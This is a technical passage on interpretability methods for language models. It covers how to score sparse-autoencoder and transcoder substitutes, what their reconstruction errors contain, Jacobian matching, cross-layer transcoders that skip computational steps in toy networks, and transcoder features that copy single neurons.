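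Interventions can also miss real causes when another part of the model compensates for their removal. Suppose feature A is active at 2 and adds 2 to a logit. A second feature, B = ReLU(1.5 − A), also adds its activation to the logit, but A keeps it inactive. The linear attribution to A is 2. If we delete A, B rises to 1.5, and the logit falls by only 0.5. Both numbers are correct. The attribution measures how much of the logit A produced on this input, which is all of it, while the effect of deletion measures how much the logit depends on A being present. Integrated gradients would also give 0.5, so its closer match to patching doesn't make it a better description of what produced the logit. Kamath and colleagues encountered this kind of compensation in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

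Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when either of two active causes is enough to produce it. Deleting one cause leaves the outcome unchanged, so a researcher has to delete both, and has to know which two to delete. With 200 active features there are 19,900 pairs, and an outcome can also have three or more sufficient causes. Deleting random subsets of features helps because it often removes several causes at once, but Ma and colleagues could sample the subsets well only by limiting the test to 16 features at one position, so a sufficient cause elsewhere in the model would still hide the effect.

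## Substitution tests and the part the features leave out

A substitution test replaces the whole activation vector x with its sparse reconstruction x̂, whereas an intervention changes a few features and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers make the replacement at one layer or at all of them, run the model from there, and measure how much of its behaviour remains. If x̂ lacks something that later layers use, studying the features won't reveal it. A good score shows only that the behaviour matches, so a complete explanation also needs other evidence.

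### Scoring a substitute

The simplest measure doesn't require running the rest of the model. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error by the variation of the activations around their mean x̄:

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²,

where both sums run over many tokens. Papers often report 1 − FVU, the explained variance. Suppose activations have two entries, with a variance of 99 in the first and 1 in the second. An SAE that reconstructs the first entry perfectly and always outputs the mean for the second has an FVU of 1/100 = 0.01, which looks excellent. But if later layers use only the second entry to tell whether the subject is plural, they have lost that information entirely. FVU weights each direction by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much the model uses it.

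Other measures look at the output. KL divergence compares the probability p that the original gives each possible next token with the substitute's probability q:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q).

If the original model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.2, while the substitute gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The mean KL can hide rare failures, because a mean of 0.05 could come from a small discrepancy on every token or from 99 perfect matches and a KL of 5 on the hundredth token.

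Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. In the example they agree, although the probability of "are" has doubled. If the probabilities had instead been 0.51 and 0.49 in the original and 0.49 and 0.51 in the substitute, the models would disagree, even though the KL would be only 0.0008. The score also depends on the text, because even a poor substitute usually agrees with the original where the next token is obvious.

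Loss recovered compares the substitute's prediction loss with the loss after deleting the activation altogether:

(L_deleted − L_substitute) / (L_deleted − L_original).

If a model's loss is 3.0 with the original activation, 3.4 with the substitute and 11.0 with the activation set to zero, the substitute recovers 7.6/8 = 95% of the loss added by zeroing. Setting the activation to its mean does less damage. If the loss is then 5.0, the same substitute recovers only 1.6/2 = 80%. A high percentage may therefore mean only that removing the activation was very damaging.

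Scores of this form also become unstable when the denominator is small. The faithfulness measure of Marks and colleagues has the same form, and researchers saw this problem when they repeated one of the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The model had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with the right verb form. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83. But on many sentences the full model barely preferred the right verb, and their scores fell far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept only the sentences on which the model was confident, a third of the total, the mean dropped to 0.53. Even this average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

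### Scores for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use two further scores for attribution graphs, both based on the normalized edges described earlier, where the absolute weights of all edges into a node sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to token embeddings rather than error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features and embeddings, with more weight on influential nodes.

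In the made-up "Michael Jordan" graph, the output C got 30% of its input from feature A, 60% from feature B and 10% from an error term, and B got all its input from A. Suppose that A in turn gets 80% of its input from the embedding of "Jordan" and 20% from another error term. A's total influence on C is 0.9, so the embedding's is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and this is the replacement score. The completeness score uses weights of 1 for C, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for A:

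(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.9) = 0.89.

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because losses multiply along a path, so it tends to favor designs with shorter paths. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37, while their CLT had 0.80 and 0.61. The two were almost equally complete at each step, and a rough calculation suggests that most of the gap in replacement scores comes from the number of steps. Using the average path lengths from their capital-city prompt, 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for the CLT, 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60. If the original model does take the intermediate steps, the CLT gets its higher score partly by skipping them.

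Neither score measures whether the features have been interpreted correctly, because a feature assigned the wrong meaning counts as much as any other. The same is true of the exact sums in the graph.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but lowers both scores, since the discarded nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the full graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and harsher pruning left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues don't score the simplified diagrams they draw by hand, because these omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem.

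### How much behaviour survives

The result of a substitution test depends heavily on how many layers researchers replace. Replacing one layer does little damage, as with the skip transcoder of Paulo and colleagues, because the other layers are unchanged and receive nearly normal inputs. When researchers replace every layer, the errors compound, partly because the substitutes weren't trained on such distorted inputs. The result depends even more on whether the substitutes include error terms. If they do, the output on the original prompt matches the original model's by construction, so the test doesn't measure how well the substitutes work.

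Some of the highest published figures are hard to interpret for this reason. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents store facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. It uses transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen trained for four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Top-1 agreement with the original models was between 97.3% and 98.7%, which is two to four disagreements per model on 150 prompts. The mean KL was at most 0.0026.

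The paper doesn't state whether this test included error terms. If it did, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and rounding could account for the few mismatches. If it didn't, the prompts may still have made agreement easy, because each one ends partway through a fixed format, and in one of the three tasks the next word has to be one of four commands. Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. This inference fails if the test included error terms, because they could contain the missing computation.

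*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library for training CLTs and reports the most recent open results for them. The CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70–80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95. Training the Llama CLT, which has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly on the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they minimize reconstruction error as a proxy.

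The biggest open collection is *Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. It contains SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It has CLTs, which take much more compute to train, for only the two smallest models. The collection is well suited to substitution tests because it varies one choice at a time. Dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, the target number of active features ranges from 10 to 150, and the transcoders come with and without a skip path. Some come in several versions that differ only in the random seed, which helps separate the effect of a design from chance.

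McDougall and colleagues also fine-tune a few dictionaries on the output of the whole model. The objective is

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL,

where MSE is the reconstruction error, KL compares the model's predictions with and without the substitute, and β sets the relative weight of the two. Training treats α as a constant, which puts both terms on the same scale whatever the layer. Fine-tuning of this kind should improve the KL in a substitution test. But the improvement is weaker evidence that the features are right, since training may now alter them in any way that repairs the output.

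Hanna and colleagues list the older open suites that work with their *circuit-tracer* library, including per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, and CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

The clearest test of a full replacement is still the one Ameisen and colleagues reported in March 2025. They replaced all the MLPs of their 18-layer research model with a CLT of 10 million features, added no error terms, and let the attention layers respond normally. The most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They excluded easy cases by testing only those where the original model's most likely token was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Agreement increased with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

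| Substitute | Model | Layers replaced | Error terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | all MLPs | not stated | top-1 agreement 97.3–98.7% |
| CLTs, Draye and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | all MLPs | in the graphs | replacement score about 0.8, completeness about 0.95 |
| CLT, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | all MLPs | none | top-1 agreement 50% on selected tokens |
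| CLT, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | all MLPs | yes | exact match by construction |
| Skip transcoder, Paulo and colleagues | Pythia-160M | one MLP | none | loss 0.73% higher |

The same CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%, averaged over layers. So a substitute whose error looks moderate in each layer can still give a different most likely token from the original model in half of the harder cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features. Reconstruction error also doesn't reliably rank substitutes. As the next section describes, pruned neurons can match a model's outputs better than transcoders do while reconstructing its layers worse.

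The graph scores in the table don't reliably rank the CLTs, because the models and prompts differ and, as the calculation above shows, the score depends heavily on how many steps the graph contains. The CLTs of Draye and colleagues have a higher replacement score than the 0.61 in the "telephone" example, yet they explain less variance than the CLT behind that example.

### Are the errors worse than noise?

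In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that SAE reconstruction errors in GPT-2 Small change the model's predictions far more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee was testing whether the error acts like random noise, most of which later layers might ignore. The test replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation. The KL was about two to four and a half times as large for the reconstruction, depending on the layer. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short because the sparsity penalty shrinks the activations, but correcting their length didn't eliminate the difference.

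An SAE's error may raise KL more than a random error of the same length because more of it lies in directions that affect later layers. Suppose activations have 1,000 entries and there are only ten such directions. On average, 1% of a random error's squared length lies along those ten. An SAE's error is what remains of a real activation after subtracting the reconstruction, so a larger share may lie there. For small errors, KL grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so a share of 3% would roughly triple the KL.

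Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied with a better baseline. They used random errors that follow the statistics of real activations, and so fall mostly in directions the model uses. Compared with these, the KL from SAE errors was no longer unusually high. SAE errors therefore don't seem especially harmful, but they do as much damage as other realistic changes to an activation, so they aren't harmless noise.

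### What the errors contain

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in the errors by fitting a linear map from the activation x to the error ε. The map predicted about half of the error vector, and a linear fit predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's size.

Two simple cases help explain why a linear map can predict only part of the error. Suppose the SAE has no feature for some unit direction d, which is orthogonal to all the features it does have. The error then contains (d·x)d, which is a linear function of x. Now suppose a feature activates by mistake because a similar one is present. This happens only above a threshold, so a linear map can't capture it. On this reading, the linear part contains mostly features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, while much of the nonlinear part comes from the SAE itself.

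Results from larger dictionaries fit this reading. With the number of active features held constant, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same. If this trend continues, enlarging the dictionary won't eliminate the error. Large SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as small ones. The nonlinear part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues could reduce the nonlinear part only slightly with a better method for choosing the active features. Using SAE features from an earlier layer as additional inputs helped more, which suggests that errors in neighbouring layers are related.

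Later researchers tested what the errors do when Gemma 2 2B processes "The girls that the assistants hate". They replaced the error terms in the residual stream at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then reset some of the SAE features to their original values while keeping the errors at their averages. Resetting the most important "plural subject" feature in layer 18 had no effect, but resetting the 25 strongest features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to about 0.8, and resetting a few features from layers 16 to 21 was enough to restore it fully. In a separate experiment that removed errors from four layers at a time, the errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and those after layer 18 mattered very little.

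The errors seem to hold intermediate results that later layers turn into proper features. The researchers favour an explanation called cross-layer superposition, in which the model assembles a feature over several layers and the SAE for any one layer receives only an unfinished piece. But the SAEs could also have missed some ordinary features in the earlier layers, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Another weakness is that features shortly before the output may already contain the answer, so restoring them would repair the model's performance whatever the errors had contributed. The last layer's error was an exception, because no set of features could make up for its loss.

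Cross-layer superposition is also one reason McDougall and colleagues trained skip transcoders. When a feature passes through a layer unchanged or changes linearly there, the skip path can handle it, so the sparse features can describe what is new in that layer.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit well into an SAE's sum of separate directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points in order around one circle and the months of the year as points on another. They call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together.

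If Monday is day 0, the position of day k on an ideal circle is

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

No single direction can represent this. Along the first axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. An SAE can still reconstruct the days with seven features, one for each day. Neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, so with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7, each day activates only its own feature, and the reconstruction is perfect. But a vector halfway between Monday and Tuesday has a dot product of 0.90 with both, so both features activate and the reconstruction is 62% too long.

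Even where the error is zero, a list of seven separate features, one for each day of the week, doesn't show that Tuesday comes after Monday. That information is in the angles between the decoder directions. The model may well use it, because "two days from Monday" is a rotation by two sevenths of a circle. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved such problems, and the results suggest that the models use the circles to compute the answers.

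A linear explanation can handle part of this. Rotating by a fixed amount is linear, and a matrix with four entries describes it completely. In terms of the seven day features it becomes a table of 49 virtual weights, which is correct but hides the simple rule. If the number of days to add also varies, the model has to combine two angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Each term is a product of two quantities, one from each angle, so a first-order approximation leaves out the product of their changes, as it does in a bilinear layer.

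The addition features that Ameisen and colleagues found, such as the one for 6 + 9, work like entries in a lookup table. They contrast this with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from the representations of numbers and found a few directions that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Much of the model's performance survived when Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only these directions, which fits an algorithm that adds by turning the hands of several clocks. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their features may not be the most economical description, and that some of the less important ones may be artefacts of the periodic representation. But the clock algorithm doesn't account for other features, such as one for numbers that start with 95. The lookup table and the clocks may both be partial descriptions of the same computation.

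### Influence without an explanation

In an attribution graph, an error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph shows how much the term contributes to later features and to the output, but not what it represents or where it came from. If the replacement score is 0.61, for example, 39% of the influence on the output starts in error terms.

Estimates of the size of this influence can still be accurate. In the Gemma 2 experiments, gradient estimates for the residual stream's error terms correlated almost perfectly with the effects of patching them. Unlike attribution graphs, the method of Marks and colleagues also estimates connections into error terms, but these connections didn't make the terms much easier to understand. At the last word of "The girls that the assistants hate", errors in earlier layers mainly influenced errors in later layers. An error term strongly influenced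 an important feature, the one for a plural subject, only in layer 17. A reader of this circuit can trace the influence through many layers without learning what any of the steps compute.

Larger dictionaries reduce the problem. Ameisen and colleagues report large but diminishing gains in their graph scores from adding features. But larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. With a larger dictionary, an explanation may therefore leave less to the error terms but need more features to describe one simple fact.

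Unusual inputs are the hardest case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but the researchers could not trace what in the request had activated them. Hanna and colleagues warn more generally that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error terms.

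## Toy models and Jacobian comparisons

Researchers can't directly check whether a substitute follows the same steps as a large language model, because nobody knows what those steps are. Some therefore work with tiny networks whose steps they know in advance. Others compare the Jacobians of the substitute and the original layer, because a substitute that computes its output the same way should also respond the same way to small changes in the input.

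### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah trained transcoders to imitate the absolute value of each entry of a vector:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

Each entry of a training vector was zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The correct solution therefore has two features per entry, one for positive values and one for negative values. The transcoder learned almost exactly these features.

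Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

p ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This "datapoint feature" detects p and writes p. The absolute value function has no special rule for p, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original hadn't.

The sparsity penalty is lower with the datapoint feature. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, which produces all three outputs. The right answer needs three active features to produce them, so the datapoint feature cuts the penalty on p to roughly a third.

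This saving requires the ordinary features to stay inactive on p, and in the experiment their encoder directions had rotated so that they did. For example, the feature for x₁ might become ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), which is 1 for (1, 0, 0, …) and 0 for p. But on (1, 1, 0, …) the rotated features give 0.4 in the first two entries instead of 1. Memorizing p is therefore worthwhile only if p is common and the inputs reconstructed less accurately as a result are rare. Olah found that datapoint features depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

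A datapoint feature isn't always a mistake, because language models memorize some passages and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. But such a feature looks the same whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms agree at p but respond differently to a small change in the input. If x₁ rises by 0.1, the true function raises only the first output, while the datapoint feature in the example above raises all three outputs by 0.1. For the first three entries, the true function's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, and the transcoder's is a matrix of ones. Treated as lists of nine numbers, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 3/(√3 × 3) = 0.58.

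Olah gives a more general reason to compare Jacobians, which is that they stay the same when a layer's weights change but the function it computes does not. For example, one can reorder the layer's neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum over the active neurons of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so it also reflects which neurons are active together.

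The proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the example, the penalty at p is 6 for the datapoint feature, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing full Jacobians would be far too slow for a real layer. Olah therefore multiplies both by a random vector v and penalizes ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², which has the same average up to a constant factor and takes little computation. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

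Olah describes these results as preliminary and asks readers to treat every claim with low confidence. One problem is that a transcoder can satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. It can add features with large weights, and therefore steep slopes, but with such negative biases that they barely activate. These features change the Jacobian a lot but add little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty closer to counting active features reduces the problem.

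A perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose a single feature is active and the model spreads it over ten neurons that each help represent other things too. The Jacobian then contains one strong map from an input direction to an output direction, plus nine weak ones that are by-products of superposition. If the strong map has strength 3 and each weak map has strength 1, a substitute with only the right feature would have a cosine similarity of 3/√18 ≈ 0.71 with the original, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that the mechanism is wrong.

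### A substitute that skips a step

A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer at a time, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge. A CLT has more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows what can go wrong in a network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, so that the first MLP computes

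e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If both XORs are true, two of the four intermediate values are 1 and i is 1; otherwise i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second MLP read only e, f, g and h, as the original does. Given enough sparsity pressure, the CLT turned the two-step calculation into a lookup table. It had no active features in the second layer, and eight first-layer features supplied the outputs of both MLPs. Four of them each recognized one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the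 other four each detected that one of the XORs was false.

An idealized version of one of these features is

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3),

which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. It can write e and g to the first MLP's output and i to the second's. An attribution graph would then show i coming straight from the inputs, with no influence from e or g. In the original, setting e to 0 on this input changes i from 1 to 0. The graph predicts that i would stay at 1.

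### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The loss function encourages such shortcuts. When an input makes the expression true, the original network has three active neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second. The CLT needs only one active feature, provided that writing to both layers adds little to the loss.

A CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the joint length of all of a feature's decoder vectors, and N decoders of length 1 have a joint length of √N. If the penalty for a feature with one decoder is tanh(1) = 0.76, an equally active feature with four decoders has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, while four separate features with one decoder each would have a total penalty of 3.05. If training instead fixes the number of active features, as in TopK designs, extra decoders add no penalty.

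The researchers suggest penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoders, so that four decoders are penalized as much as four features. They hadn't tested this when they proposed it. A commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune.

Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers reduces the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. This would prevent long jumps, but a feature could still skip a step within its five layers.

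Both toy models prove that a substitute can match a layer's outputs with the wrong mechanism, and they show which part of the training objective rewards this. They can't show how often it happens in language models. The Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs and the CLT had 32 features per layer, so the CLT had room for a separate feature for each input. A lookup table for 40 binary variables could need a trillion entries, and at that size the shortcut may no longer have a lower training loss than the correct mechanism.

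### Signs of step-skipping in language models

The researchers had no known circuits to compare against, so they looked for side effects of step-skipping. If early features do computation that belongs in later layers, a CLT should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones. The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the activations alone.

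The pattern is less simple in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. It activates 360 features per token and can distribute them freely across layers. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4, because the middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the ease of writing to later layers. They also say that earlier features partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. So this CLT shifts some features to earlier layers, but doesn't put them all at the start.

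CLTs are designed to represent a feature once when several layers merely amplify it, which also produces many active features early on. An early feature that writes to a late layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the CLT has skipped a step. Telling the two cases apart requires blocking what one layer passes to the next in the original model. Most of the effect should survive if the later layer only amplifies the feature, but the behaviour should break down if that layer transforms an intermediate result.

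The researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with an open CLT and with an open set of per-layer transcoders. They report the number of prompts inconsistently, as both 60 and 45. For each prompt, they added up the positive contributions to the top output by layer. The running total grew roughly in proportion to depth with the per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT. But the CLT and the transcoders came from separate projects, so training differences may explain part of the gap.

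The researchers' most detailed example is a passage from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, this prediction comes from two groups of late features. The first promotes forms of the word "sell", and the second responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

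The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identify a token. The per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorized text, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorization.

The steering experiment shows that the verb direction can affect the output, including on text the model can't have memorized, but not that the model relies on this direction for the real licence. The researchers accept that the CLT may be right in this case and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

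### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

One commenter objected that the Boolean example lacked an input on which the CLT and the original model give different outputs. The commenter argued that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, welcomed the proposed test but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, since two models with different circuits could give the same output on every input.

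The Boolean network is nearly such a case. Four idealized features like the one above, one for each combination that makes the expression true, sum to i on the 16 training inputs and on all other inputs between −1 and 1. The sum differs from the original network only outside this range, for example at (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), where the original gives i = 1 and the sum gives 0. Changing e inside the network reveals the difference immediately. The mechanism therefore matters to anyone using a circuit to predict the effect of an edit, even if it makes no difference to the outputs on any ordinary input.

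Another commenter argued that a single layer is enough to solve the Boolean task, so a one-layer explanation might be acceptable. Lange answered that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solved the task, and the original model used two steps. The same commenter thought the licence example might show only that the CLT had missed one feature. Lange agreed that it had, but argued that the loss makes such omissions likely, and said the group was working on more cases. He also said he couldn't explain why CLTs do badly on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest for a lookup table.

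### Features that copy neurons

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but their features may still not match the parts of the MLP they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons.

All these models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output is σ(g)u, where g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the output is about gu and its gradient is

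u w_gate + g w_up.

If g and u are also similar in size, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its output. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single unit.

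Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. In one transcoder, they were 7% of the features in the second half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% of the active ones. Across the 13 transcoders, they made up 14% to 59% of the active features in the second half of the model. They were usually less common in early layers.

To find out which features follow the MLP's own computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

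J_transcoder = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ,

where d_f is a feature's decoder direction and e_f its encoder direction, so one can compute it for any subset of features. They measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the score was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for the neuron features alone. For all the remaining features together, it was about 0.05.

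A cosine similarity of 0.3 is low. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 0.3² = 9% of the squared norm of the MLP's. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because the number of active features limits the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only as many of the MLP's most active neurons as there were active features, the cosine similarity in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's, and close to the best possible for any matrix of that rank. The rank limit is therefore not the main problem in those layers.

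If superposition blurs the Jacobian, as Olah suggests, a good set of features would also score below 1. That may explain some of the gap between 0.3 and 1, but it hardly explains a score of 0.05 for features that are supposed to improve on neurons. However, the test covers only infinitesimal changes. A feature might predict the effect of a large change, such as removing a concept from the input, better than its slope at one point suggests, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this.

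Shabalin and Piotrowski do report one intervention on a known computation, addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which Feucht and colleagues had traced largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. In three open transcoders, they found features that copy these neurons. Removing these features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same directions, but none had a strong effect.

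The remaining features still have meaning. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to "red". These features describe the activation more clearly than the neurons do, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses "red" as a unit at that point.

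### Do the same features come back?

If a feature reflects something in the model, it should appear again when the transcoder is retrained with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder directions (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

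| Type | Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the smallest TopK dictionary, 78% of the stable features are neuron features. A dictionary about 30 times larger has only slightly more than twice as many stable features. Even with a million features, 22,000 are stable, about as many as the layer's 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice.

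The JumpReLU result doesn't fit this account. At least 54,000 features in that transcoder are stable without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. These features weaken their claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP, especially since the low Jacobian scores also come from JumpReLU transcoders.

A feature that is stable across seeds may still reflect a common pattern in the text rather than a step in the model. Olah's datapoint feature would probably appear with every seed because the training data causes it, yet the original function contains nothing like it.

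A further experiment suggests that the training objective leaves many features undetermined. In TopK transcoders, features that don't copy neurons often stay close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder directions to those of neurons instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss as before, but faster. Two quite different dictionaries can therefore have the same loss, so loss can't be used to choose between the explanations they give.

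### Better outputs with worse reconstruction

Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether a substitute preserves the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a substitute from the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token. Without correction, its fraction of variance unexplained in Gemma 3 4B was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output.

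With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than with transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same in the other models they tested. The reconstruction error was still much higher than with transcoders, and further corrections reduced it without improving the predictions. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn to reconstruct doesn't affect behaviour. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they trained the linear map partly on the KL divergence itself, which gives the neurons an advantage over a transcoder trained only to reconstruct.

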